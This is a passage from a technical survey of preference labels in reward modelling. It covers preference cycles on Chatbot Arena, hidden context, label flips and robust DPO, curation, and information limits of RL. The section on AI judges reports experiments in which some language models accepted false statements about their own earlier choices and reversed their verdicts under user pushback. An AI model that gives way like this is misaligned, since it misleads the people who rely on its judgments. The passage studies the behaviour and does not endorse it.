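| A over C | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 88% | 75% |

More labels with the same mix of pairs would only make the developer more certain of these scores, but a different mix would change them. For small ε, A gets the highest score if B and C are compared less than a third as often as each of the other two pairs. The winner therefore depends on which pairs the developer collects, as well as on what annotators think.

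### A test on Chatbot Arena

Xing looked for such inconsistencies in 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes on answers from 64 language models. After dropping ties (31% of the votes) and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models. The test treats each model as an item, so it checks whether one score per model can explain how often each model beats the others.

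Most of the pattern fits such scores. Xing measured the squared log-odds, weighted by the number of votes, and found that 4.2% of the total was cyclic, meaning that no scores could account for it. Chance alone produces some cycles because each pair has a limited number of votes. To estimate this effect, Xing simulated 2,000 datasets in which the best-fitting scores were exactly right. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% and exceeded 3.5% in one simulation in twenty. Chance alone would produce a share of at least 4.2% with a probability of 0.008.

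The result remained significant when Xing required 50 or 200 votes per pair, but it weakened to p = 0.06 when ties counted as half a win for each model.

The inconsistency is also small. Describing the votes with the best-fitting scores instead of the actual rates loses 0.0034 bits per comparison, or about 0.0013 bits after correcting for sampling noise. A typical label, by contrast, carries perhaps 0.36 bits about which response is better.

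But a small loss doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. In the three-response example, setting ε to 0.05 also produces a loss of 0.0013 bits per comparison, and B still overtakes A. The majorities in that example are narrow, at 51%, 51% and 56%, as is common when responses are similar in quality.

The average also reveals little about hard prompts. If all the inconsistency came from one vote in a hundred, each of those votes would lose roughly 0.13 bits, more than a third of what a typical label carries. Xing found the largest cyclic share, 8.1%, on coding prompts, where answers take effort to check. The share expected by chance was 4.5%, but with so few votes the difference could itself be chance (p = 0.088). There was no excess on mathematical prompts, where answers also take effort to check. Inconsistencies on different prompts can also cancel out when a test combines them. And the test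 can't detect a problem that voters overlook in every comparison, because scores can fit those votes perfectly.

A cyclic pattern also doesn't prove that attention is the cause. Suppose three equally large groups of users rank three models: A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B. Two-thirds of users prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Every user is consistent and attentive, but the combined votes form a cycle. Pooling prompts can have the same effect if each model is strong on different subjects. Xing acknowledges this, and that the platform chose which models to compare.

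### When labels mix people and purposes

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator was, what mood they were in and how they read the instructions. Hidden context limits what a developer can learn from pooled labels, even when every annotator pays full attention.

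"Distributional Preference Learning" gives the example of a chatbot that advises school students on applying to university in the United States. Some of its answers mention the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of the students who give feedback have high incomes and find this information slightly annoying, so they lose 1 point each, while the other 20% gain 10 points each. Mentioning the grant is then worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points on average. But 80% of the labels favour leaving it out, so the reward model will learn to score answers without it higher.

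Unlimited labels would not help, because the labels would be exactly the same if the low-income students gained only 3 points. The average would then be −0.2, and leaving the grant out would be the better policy. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover even the order of average rewards from comparisons with hidden context.

They also found that if every pair of responses is equally common, the standard Bradley–Terry fit instead ranks responses by their Borda count. A response's Borda count is its average probability of being chosen over the other responses. The name comes from a voting system in which candidates earn points for every rival ranked below them. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that DPO also ranks responses by Borda count.

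The Borda count explains the reversal in Xing's example. With ε = 0.4, A wins 60% of the time against each rival, for an average of 60%. B wins 40% of the time against A and 88% against C, for an average of 64%. A beats each rival by majority vote, but B has the higher Borda count. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known weakness of the Borda count, which can pass over an option that beats every other head-to-head. The rule also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences, because they can hurt a strong rival more by ranking it last than by answering honestly.

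Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model fitted to pooled labels still ranks responses correctly by average reward if the variation from hidden context has the same distribution for every response and is independent between responses. Careless slips fit these conditions reasonably well, but the Pell Grant case doesn't, because one answer matters enormously to a few people and the other doesn't.

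They found a practical effect in HH-RLHF, a dataset that mixes labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness. They trained reward models on each kind of label and on both together, then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

| Training labels | Harmful answer scored above safe one | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
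| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The hidden context here was the question the annotators were answering, which a developer could record. But the same problem arises when annotators interpret one question in different ways, and recording the question would not show which interpretation each annotator used.

Models that predict a range of rewards for each response, like the one trained on MultiPref, can flag some of these cases, but they rely on assumptions that comparisons can't check. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that multiplying the average rewards and their spreads by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged. It resolves the ambiguity by adding information on how likely a single response is to exceed each of two fixed thresholds. According to *Learning Correlated Reward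 Models* (2025), comparisons between two responses also can't reveal whether people who like one response tend to like another. The paper recommends asking people to choose the best of three responses.

### Three meanings of an even split

Developers may want to know at least why annotators disagree, because the right response depends on the reason. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous choices between two responses reveal only the average direction of preference. An even split could mean that each annotator wavers, that two camps firmly disagree, or that nobody has a preference but the form requires an answer. Collecting more choices of the same kind can't separate these cases, but two changes to the procedure can:

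| Situation | Two annotators disagree | One annotator disagrees with their own earlier answer | Annotators who choose "no preference" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each annotator wavers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two camps firmly disagree | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Asking the same people twice separates firm disagreement from the other cases, and offering a "no preference" option separates wavering from indifference. In general, if τ measures lasting differences between annotators, on a scale from 0 to 1, then

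τ / 2 = disagreement between annotators − disagreement of annotators with themselves

The formula assumes that an annotator's two answers are independent, given their lasting preferences. People who remember their first answer and repeat it will seem to have firmer preferences than they do. Saravanan and colleagues tested their methods only on simulated data, though the proofs don't depend on the simulations.

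A developer who has only anonymous choices can't know whether to average out disagreement between annotators, train different models for different users, or have the chatbot ask what the user wants. Lasting disagreement may also come from some annotators consistently overlooking the same problem, rather than from a difference in values.

### Does limited capacity make more labels useless?

Cao argues for a different limit, which comes from how much information people can get across. Suppose there are M equally likely targets, meaning things a person might want, and each piece of feedback can carry at most C bits about the target. If L is the minimum loss from acting on the wrong target, then

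average loss ≥ L × (1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M)

Specifying one of 2²⁰ possible targets, about a million, takes 20 bits. If the capacity is 5 bits, the loss is at least 1 − 6/20 = 70% of L. When a wrong guess is a total failure and a right one incurs no loss, L is the worst possible loss, so the learner must fail at least 70% of the time. The number of labels doesn't appear in the formula, and Cao concludes that adding labels alone cannot reduce the loss below this bound.

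Xing's bound for picking the right reward function among many candidates has nearly the same form, and both rest on a theorem called Fano's inequality. In bits, it is

probability of error ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ + 1) / log₂ M

where d₁ is a limit on the information from the first label, d₂ from the second, and so on. If each label can provide 5 bits, one label gives the same 70% as Cao's formula. Two labels lower the minimum to 45%, and after four it disappears. At 0.36 bits per label, it disappears after 53. This doesn't guarantee that 53 labels are enough, but the bound no longer rules out success.

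The two results differ because they make different assumptions about the target. Xing keeps one reward function fixed while the labels accumulate. In Cao's model, each sample has a new target, and the learner gets only one piece of feedback about it. Information still adds up over the dataset in Cao's analysis, by as much as 5 bits per sample in this example, but each new target takes 20 bits to specify.

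Cao's assumption fits a user with an unusual purpose who sends a single short message. Labels from other people's conversations can't reveal that purpose if it is unrelated to theirs. But a developer who trains a reward model usually wants to learn standards that apply across many prompts, such as how much accuracy matters compared with friendliness. Thousands of labels carry information about the same standards, so Xing's assumption fits better, and low capacity slows learning but doesn't prevent it.

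More labels are useless when each one adds zero to the sum in Xing's formula. This happens when annotators never notice a difference, or when an unknown default could explain their choices equally well. An annotator who could convey 5 bits at a time would not help either if none of those bits were about that difference.

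## What bad labels do to reward models, and how they are repaired

The simplest kind of bad label is a random flip, in which the dataset records the opposite of what a careful annotator would have chosen. Researchers study flips by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of an existing dataset's pairs, then training a reward model on the result. Reward models trained this way still work despite a surprising number of flips.

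### Why random flips do limited harm

Suppose a share q of annotators would choose response B, and each label has a probability e of recording the opposite choice. B will then win this share of the comparisons in the dataset:

observed share = (1 − e)q + e(1 − q) = 1/2 + (1 − 2e)(q − 1/2)

Flipped labels move the split towards 50–50, but they reverse the majority only if the flip rate e exceeds 1/2. In the rice example, fully attentive annotators choose B 88% of the time. If 30% of the labels are flipped, that figure falls to 65%, and a reward model trained on enough labels will still score B higher.

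Flipped labels mainly reduce the information each label carries. When two responses are evenly matched, flipping labels with probability e acts like a lower attention multiplier, with 1 − 2e in place of β, so each label keeps (1 − 2e)² of its Fisher information about the reward difference.

| Flip rate | Information left per label | Labels needed to replace one clean label |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 1.6 |
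| 20% | 36% | 2.8 |
| 30% | 16% | 6.25 |
| 40% | 4% | 25 |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

Clear comparisons lose even more information. If 88% of annotators would choose B, flipping 30% of the labels leaves only 7% of the information about the size of the reward difference.

HH-RLHF has 160,800 training pairs. With an extra 30% of its labels flipped, it would carry about as much information as 26,000 of the original pairs, a loss of 84%. But accuracy depends only weakly on the amount of data. Shen and colleagues measured how much reward models gain each time a dataset doubles in size, and in the dataset that gained most, each doubling added 2.4 to 4.7% to accuracy. Losing 84% of the information is like halving a dataset 2.6 times, so it should lower accuracy by roughly 6 to 12 points on that dataset and by less on the others.

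### Noisy test labels hide the damage

Developers usually measure a reward model by how often it agrees with held-out labels, which contain mistakes too. If the model is right with probability a, and test labels are wrong with probability t, independently of the model's own mistakes, then

measured accuracy = a(1 − t) + (1 − a)t

One estimate put the error rate in HH-RLHF at 24.5%. With test labels that noisy, a model that is right 90% of the time will score about 70%, and a perfect model 75.5%. Measured changes in accuracy will be about half the true changes (1 − 2t, where t is the error rate), so a reward model that gets 10 points worse will appear to have lost only about 5.

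A reward model can also score higher than this formula allows if it has learned the annotators' shared biases. When the model and the annotators both favour the longer of two answers for no good reason, their agreement counts as a correct prediction.

### Stable accuracy, shrinking margins

In 2024, Shen and colleagues flipped labels in four public datasets, then used the data to train reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept 79 to 95% of their best accuracy. The researchers concluded that performance hardly suffers until the flip rate reaches 30 to 40%.

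Those percentages are less impressive than they look, because guessing gets half of pairs right. If a model's best accuracy is 70%, guessing achieves 71% of that. A model that keeps 79% of its best accuracy is right about 55% of the time, so it has lost almost three-quarters of its advantage over guessing.

Wu ran a similar experiment on HH-RLHF in 2026 but also measured the reward margin, which is the average difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. Flipping 16% of the labels halved the margin for a model with 86 million parameters, and flipping 33% halved it for one with 2 billion. Accuracy fell only slightly at first, by 0.9 points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%, but with 50% flipped it fell by 17.4 points, to chance level.

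The two studies are consistent because random flips rarely change which response scores higher, which is all that accuracy measures, but they do shrink the margin between the scores. With 30% flips, no response can win more than about 70% of comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry model that fits the labels exactly cannot score two responses more than 0.85 points apart. The rice answers, which differ by 2 points, would end up 0.63 apart. Shen and colleagues saw the same effect in their models, whose predicted probabilities clustered around 50% as they added flips.

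A developer can correct for margins that shrink uniformly. If every reward difference halves, the effect on the policy is the same as doubling λ, the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so halving λ undoes it. Changes in the ranking are harder to undo, and they may barely change accuracy. With 10% of labels flipped, Wu's smaller model ranked 11% of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points because about 5% of pairs changed from wrong to right while 6% changed from right to wrong. Some of these changes might have occurred between any two training runs.

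The scores also correlated more strongly with response length as the labels got worse. The correlation was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.29 with 30% of them flipped. With 50% flipped, the labels contained no information, so the model's remaining tendency to rank longer responses higher (a rank correlation of 0.39) must have come from somewhere else, such as the network's pretraining.

To see how this affects the choice of responses, Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model selected the answer it scored highest (best-of-N sampling), and the reward model trained on the original labels then scored the selections. Selecting with a model trained on uncorrupted labels raised the average score by 0.335, but this gain shrank as more labels were flipped and disappeared at 50%. Every corrupted model still gave its own selections higher scores as the number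 of answers grew, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have seen steady improvement. The model that scored the selections was trained on HH-RLHF, so the test measures how far the other models departed from it, not whether people would have liked their selections less.

Which labels are wrong matters as much as how many. When Wu flipped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the signal almost vanished, and the smaller model ranked 40% of test pairs differently. Flipping the 30% with the largest margins changed the ranking of only 23%. Wu attributes this to close pairs contributing most to what a reward model learns. This is worrying because people also make most of their mistakes on close pairs. But annotators who can't tell two responses apart would get about half of the labels right by guessing, whereas the experiment reversed all of them, so it is closer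 to a test of systematic bias on hard pairs than of carelessness.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

*PORT* (2026) sorts repairs for noisy labels into three groups: smoothing the labels, filtering out bad ones, and giving pairs different weights. A simple form of smoothing, called conservative DPO, assumes a flip rate f and trains on a mixture of both possible labels:

conservative loss = (1 − f) × loss(label) + f × loss(reversed label)

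Label smoothing keeps the model from becoming overconfident but doesn't undo the flips. If a share f of the labels is wrong, smoothing at rate f acts like a second round of flips. Together, the flips and the smoothing multiply small reward differences by (1 − 2f)², whereas the flips alone multiply them by 1 − 2f.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the second term instead of adding it:

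robust loss = [(1 − f) × loss(label) − f × loss(reversed label)] / (1 − 2f)

Let L be the loss on the correct label and L′ the loss on its reverse. The dataset contains the correct label with probability 1 − f and the reverse with probability f, so the average robust loss is

[(1 − f)² − f²] L / (1 − 2f) = L

The L′ terms cancel, and (1 − f)² − f² equals 1 − 2f, so on average training proceeds as if every label were correct. The same correction works for a separate reward model.

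Chowdhury and colleagues tested robust DPO by training GPT-2, an early language model, to write positive film reviews from 10,000 comparisons with 40% of the labels flipped. A sentiment classifier scored the reviews from 0 to 1. Ordinary DPO scored 0.88, conservative DPO 0.83, and robust DPO 0.99, the same as training on clean labels. The conditions were ideal for robust DPO because the flips were random, the researchers knew the flip rate, and they had removed pairs of nearly equal quality.

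The robust loss removes the distortion caused by flipped labels without identifying which labels are wrong. It increases the effect of every label on the model, including the flipped ones, and relies on the correct labels to outnumber them. Because it can't recover the lost information, it needs, by the researchers' estimate, about 1/(1 − 2f)² times as many labels as training on clean data, the same factor as in the table above.

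It also depends on getting f right. For a given pair, the robust loss treats the true share of annotators who prefer B as

implied share = (observed share − f) / (1 − 2f)

In the rice example, flipping 30% of the labels reduces an 88% preference to 65%. A correction that assumes the true flip rate recovers the 88%. Assuming a rate of 20% recovers only 75%, and assuming 40% gives 126%, which is impossible. In that case the loss has no minimum, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart for as long as it continues.

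*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) reports how much accuracy is lost by correcting for label errors that don't exist. In simulations with no flipped labels, ordinary DPO estimated the true preferences with a relative error of 0.162. The error was 0.445 with the robust loss, which is based on the assumption that some labels are wrong.

The flip rate is hard to estimate because a 65% split could come from a strong preference with many flipped labels or a mild preference with none. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest cross-validation: trying several rates and keeping the one that works best on held-out data. A developer could also include some pairs with an obvious answer and count the mistakes, but annotators probably make fewer mistakes on those than on difficult pairs, so this would underestimate the rate for much of the dataset.

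### Errors that depend on the pair

A single flip rate is unrealistic for this reason. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead predicts a separate flip probability for each example. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) also allows the flip rate to differ by direction, so it can model annotators who mistake a good answer for a bad one more often than the reverse.

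One-sided labeling errors can reverse a majority even when they are rare. Suppose 60% of annotators would prefer B after careful thought, but a quarter of that group chooses A because of its friendly tone. Of the 40% who would prefer A, one in twenty chooses B by mistake. Only 17% of the labels are wrong, but B wins 47% of comparisons instead of 60%. A correction that assumed errors were equally likely in both directions would make the reward model score A even higher relative to B.

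Ideally, a developer would find the individual labels that are wrong, but a single label per pair limits this severely. Luo and colleagues consider a best case in which the developer already knows the true reward difference d, and a label is equally likely to be faithful or flipped. Even the best possible guess about which it is will be wrong with probability

1 / (1 + e^|d|)

Guessing a person's preference from the rewards is wrong 27% of the time if the rewards differ by 1, and half of the time if they are equal. Flipped labels, which record the opposite of what the person preferred, are less common than that, so it is harder to conclude that a suspicious label is wrong. With a reward difference of 1 and a flip rate of 16%, only about a third of labels for the lower-reward response are flips. The rest come from people who really did prefer that response.

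Luo and colleagues' method, RW-DPO, gives each label a weight between 0 and 1. At a weight of 1 the label counts fully, at 1/2 it is ignored, and at 0 it is reversed. A label keeps its full weight unless the model being trained clearly ranks the two responses the other way. Luo and colleagues compared RW-DPO with other repairs by training a small language model on 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-generated ratings. The table shows how often a reward model scored each trained model's responses above those of a model trained with ordinary DPO on unflipped labels.

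| Method | No flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Conservative DPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Robust DPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Robust DPO recovered only part of the loss, even though it was given the true flip rate. Conservative DPO made results worse, as expected if smoothing shrinks differences a second time. The two newest methods, PLC-DPO and RW-DPO, did well at every flip rate, but probably not because they found the flipped labels. PLC-DPO, which blends each label with its reverse, applied no more of its correction to flipped pairs than chance would predict. RW-DPO flagged only 30% of the flips, along with 11 to 13% of the correct labels. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO without any added flips, so they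 may work partly by making training more cautious or by reducing the effect of mistakes already in UltraFeedback.

Another approach, used by Pan and colleagues, is to compare each label with those of responses that have similar meanings, and to ignore a fixed share of the labels that fit badly. They flipped some labels in three datasets and trained models to predict the original ratings. On HelpSteer, the model trained with their method explained 31% of the variation in ratings, compared with 9% for ordinary training and 28% for the best of 15 rival methods. A language model trained with the resulting rewards also scored slightly higher on three safety tests. The method assumes that correct labels are more consistent with one another than wrong ones, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail when errors follow a pattern. For example, if most annotators always favour confident answers,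 their labels will be consistent, and the filter will keep them and discard those of the few people who checked the facts.

### Estimating who is paying attention

Some labelers are more careful than others. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) studies chatbot users who sometimes see two answers to their own question and click on the better one. These users know what they wanted, but nobody pays them to read both answers, and a company can't check their choices with test questions as it can with paid annotators.

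Cai and Li propose taking the two answers from different models, one stronger than the other. If attentive users choose the stronger model's answer with probability μ, a user with attentiveness a chooses it with probability

1/2 + a(μ − 1/2)

A user with a = 1 judges carefully, and one with a = 0 clicks at random. The formula is the same as for random flips, with a in place of 1 − 2e. On a close pair, a label from a user with a = 0.5 therefore carries about a quarter as much information as one from a fully attentive user.

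The expectation–maximisation algorithm estimates these quantities by alternating between two steps. It works out how attentive each user probably is, given the current estimate of how attentiveness varies among users, and then uses the results to update that estimate. It repeats both steps until the estimates settle. The developer can then train only on labels from users who seem attentive.

The choices alone can't determine both μ and a. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with μ = 0.6, or mostly careless (a = 0.2) with μ = 1. Cai and Li therefore assume that μ is known, and suggest estimating it from a few dozen expert judgments. That is a small sample, because with 50 judgments the standard error is about 7 percentage points, and the stronger model's advantage over an even split in this example is only 10.

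The filter also requires a fairly long history for each user, because about one in eight people who click at random 40 times will choose the stronger model at least 60% of the time by luck. A careful user who prefers the weaker model's style will look inattentive, so the filter can remove unusual tastes along with careless clicks.

### Human-guided curation

Developers can also correct labels before training. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this on an unusually large scale in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million after checking. Fewer than 500,000 of these went through full human verification, which took fewer than 20 annotators about nine months and cost between $0.10 and $0.70 per pair. At the reported pace of 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week, the number of human-verified pairs would be closer to 100,000.

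In the first stage, language models described each pair, including the type of task, how controversial it was and what a user would want from the answer. Annotators used this description, a search engine and AI assistants to decide which response was better. The researchers trained a reward model, found human-verified pairs it got wrong, and retrieved similar pairs from the unchecked pool. Several language models then labelled the retrieved pairs, with up to eight similar human-labelled examples in the prompt. The team repeated this process eight times.

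The second stage used no further human labels. It filtered the remaining millions of pairs using the AI judges, the best reward model from the first stage, and another reward model trained only on human-verified pairs.

Liu and colleagues compared several ways of labelling by relabelling their human-verified pairs:

| Who labels the pairs | Agreement on objective pairs | Agreement on subjective pairs |
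|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| AI with human curation and similar examples | 93% | 84% |

If the verified labels are correct, a label from AI alone carries about 0.19 bits on an objective pair and 0.05 on a subjective one. With human curation and similar examples in the prompt, the figures rise to 0.63 and 0.37. The annotators who produced the verified labels also used AI tools and AI-written guidelines, and the examples in the prompts came from the same verified set. The AI labels may therefore agree so closely with the verified ones partly because the two share a procedure.

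The effect on reward models is stronger evidence. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the initial dataset hardly improved the model, while about 290,000 checked pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. In a test of the first round, AI filtering alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, and human curation raised it by 2.3.

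In a separate comparison, human annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses, as in ordinary preference labelling, improved the score by only 0.4 points. Adding the descriptions of each pair brought the gain to 1.1 points, and the full procedure with search and AI tools brought it to 3.2. Most of the benefit came from helping annotators notice and check things, which corresponds to raising the attention multiplier in Xing's model.

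The pipeline also left out many difficult cases, because annotators concentrated on objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that following written guidelines may miss minority preferences. Their benchmark gains are therefore good evidence that curation corrects mistakes, but not that it preserves real differences in taste.

### AI judges as substitutes

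AI judges are much cheaper than human annotators, but it is unclear whether they could replace them altogether. Wu found that people often failed to notice when their choices had been swapped, then ran a similar test on fifteen language models. Each model compared 200 pairs from HH-RLHF and explained its choices. The experimenter then thanked the model for choosing the response it had rejected and asked why that one was better.

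Nine of the fifteen models almost always objected, accepting the false statement at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it 4 to 33% of the time. Objecting was easy because each model's earlier answer was still in the conversation. When the models had given only a choice without reasons, four of them accepted the false statement significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

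Open disagreement had a much larger effect. When the experimenter reported the choice correctly but said that the other response was much better and asked the model to reconsider, the typical model changed its mind 91% of the time. (This figure covers thirteen models, because a coding error had affected the other two.)

Wu concludes that AI judges are no remedy for unreliable human labels, but the experiment doesn't quite establish this. A judge that labels training data normally sees each pair once, and nobody argues with its choice. The results are a serious warning about procedures in which judges discuss their verdicts or a supervisor questions them, but they don't show how often a judge's first answer is wrong. A judge can also reasonably switch its choice when two responses are nearly equal. The experiment used GPT-4o-mini and other models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may stick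 to their choices better.

An AI label imitates human judgment, but it can also add information from outside the annotation process. An AI judge can run code, look up a claim or draw on medical knowledge that most annotators lack. Liu and colleagues found AI models more efficient and reliable than their annotators on mathematics and programming. An AI judge that predicts what most people would choose also removes individual annotators' mistakes, much as a majority vote does.

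An AI judge gets its information about people's preferences only from its training and its prompt, so its labels can't reflect what a particular user wanted unless one of those included it. The labels also tend to hide disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that a judge may pick a winner just as readily when annotators are divided as when they agree.

A judge's mistakes are also less likely to cancel out than those of many separate people, because a judge biased toward flattery will apply that bias to every pair. Held-out labels from the same judge won't reveal this bias.

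Other parts of an automated pipeline can produce equally uniform errors. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that went unnoticed for months, until people inspected the data by hand. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples. A few hundred human labels would probably have revealed the problem, because people would have disagreed with the dataset far more often than they disagree with one another.

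## Why training works on so few bits

A preference label carries at most one bit, and a typical one carries far less. Yet developers use such labels to turn a text predictor into a usable assistant. Training on tasks with checkable answers also relies on few bits, because a model may write thousands of words and then get only a right-or-wrong signal for its answer. Researchers have studied this kind of training more closely, and much of what they found also applies to human labels.

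### Answers and verdicts

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p. If a trainer shows it the correct answer, the answer carries −log₂ p bits, which measures how much it surprises the model. If the trainer only says whether the model's own attempt was right, this verdict carries at most H(p) bits on average:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Success rate p | Bits from the correct answer | Bits from a right-or-wrong verdict |
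|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.47 |

At a success rate of 1%, a success provides 6.6 bits, but 99 attempts in 100 fail. Each failure provides only 0.014 bits because the model was very likely to fail, so the average is 0.08 bits per attempt.

Verdicts seem to carry more information than answers above 50% because the two columns measure slightly different things. The first gives the surprise of one particular answer, and the second gives an average over both outcomes. If the model's probabilities are accurate, learning the answer is on average at least as informative as learning whether a guess was right, since anyone who knows the answer can also mark the guess.

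*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* describes a toy experiment in which a small neural network had to memorise a number between 1 and N. It needed two attempts when it was shown the number, whatever N was. When it was told only whether each guess was right, it needed 129 attempts for N = 100 and 599 for N = 500, slightly more than random guessing would take.

A preference label is closer to a verdict than to an answer, because it doesn't show what a good response would look like.

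### One bit per episode

Reinforcement learning for language models mostly uses policy gradients. The policy generates a rollout (one complete response or attempt) and receives a reward. The algorithm makes every token in the rollout more likely if the reward is above average and less likely if it is below. The gap between the reward and the average is called the advantage.

In Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from September 2025, John Schulman and his colleagues argued that this kind of training absorbs on the order of one bit per episode (a rollout and its reward), however long the rollout is. Each update to the model has the form

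update = S × advantage

where S is the direction that would make the rollout more likely. The algorithm can work out S from the model and the rollout alone, without knowing what the trainer rewards. All the information about the reward function R therefore has to come through the advantage. Given the training so far, the data processing inequality implies

I(update; R) ≤ H(advantage) ≤ log₂ B

where B is the number of different values the advantage can take. With two values, the limit is one bit. Supervised training on a written answer offers roughly one bit per token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens offers about 1,000 bits.

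In one of Thinking Machines Lab's experiments, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 maths problems. That gives at most 320,000 bits, and only if the model succeeds half the time on every problem. With a 10% success rate on every problem, the limit would be 150,000 bits. If all 32 attempts at a problem fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. The company cautions that the one-bit limit may apply only to policy gradients. An algorithm that learned to predict its environment as well as its reward could get more information from the same episode.

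### What small adapters prove

If training absorbs so little information, it should need to change very little of the model. The company tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original model and trains a small add-on called an adapter. The adapter's size depends on its rank. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, a rank-1 adapter has about 3 million. Earlier research suggests that networks can store about two bits per parameter, so this adapter could store about 6 million bits, far more than the 320,000 available from training. As predicted, a model trained with this adapter improved as much on maths problems as one whose parameters were all trainable.

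Small adapters also work with human feedback. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites a study of LLaMA-7B in which RLHF with an adapter matched or slightly beat RLHF on the full model.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on school maths problems while changing only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Its accuracy rose from 76% to 91%, and with 120 numbers it reached 95%. Supervised training on written solutions reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120.

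The trained model differs from the original by 208 bits, so it can't have stored more than that from its rewards, apart from a few bits that went into choosing settings such as the learning rate. Training used 90,000 verdicts, from three passes over 7,500 problems with four attempts at each. At most about 0.2% of the bits those verdicts could carry ended up in the model, and they were enough for a gain of 15 points.

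The result depends on the model. Llama models barely improved with fewer than five trainable numbers, but reached 85% with 500. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. They tested only maths, so the result may also depend on the subject.

The success of small adapters shows that a small change to a model can be enough, but not that each episode supplies only one bit, because a small adapter might also be enough with a much richer signal. Gernitis tested this in a 2026 Stanford course project, *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, by training a small Qwen model on maths with three kinds of reward. Before training, the model solved 37.5% of the test problems.

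| Reward | Accuracy with a rank-1 adapter | Accuracy with all parameters trained |
|---|---|---|
| One right-or-wrong verdict per rollout | 55.0% | 55.3% |
| A score for each reasoning step (best point in training) | 46.7% | 48.3% |
| A score for each token, from a stronger model | 42.7% | 42.0% |

The rank-1 adapter did about as well as full training in every case, although scores for each token could supply far more bits than a single verdict. The runs were short, with 1,600 rollouts each, so even the richest signal may not have used the adapter's full capacity.

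Larger adapters can also fail for reasons unrelated to capacity. In *Structure Over Scale* (2026), a rank-1 adapter scored 79% on hard maths problems, while a larger rank-128 adapter, whose training became unstable, scored under 5%. The smallest adapter that works is therefore a poor measure of how many bits the rewards supplied.

### Paying for a rollout before the signal arrives

A right-or-wrong signal is also expensive to obtain, since the model has to finish the whole rollout first. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord compared how much a model could learn from each token it processes:

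| Training | Maximum bits per token |
|---|---|
| Early pretraining | 16 |
| Most of pretraining | about 3 |
| Rollouts of 10,000 tokens with one verdict | 0.0001 |
| Rollouts of a million tokens with one verdict | 0.000001 |

Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but only about 3 once the model can predict most of the text. By these numbers, pretraining offers 30,000 to 3 million times as much information per token as reinforcement learning on long tasks.

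The rollout lengths are estimates, because leading companies rarely publish them. Ord based the lower estimate on DeepSeek-R1, which used 12,000 to 23,000 tokens on competition maths problems. The higher estimate is a guess at how many tokens a model needs for software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. Both calculations assume one verdict per rollout and a success rate near 50%.

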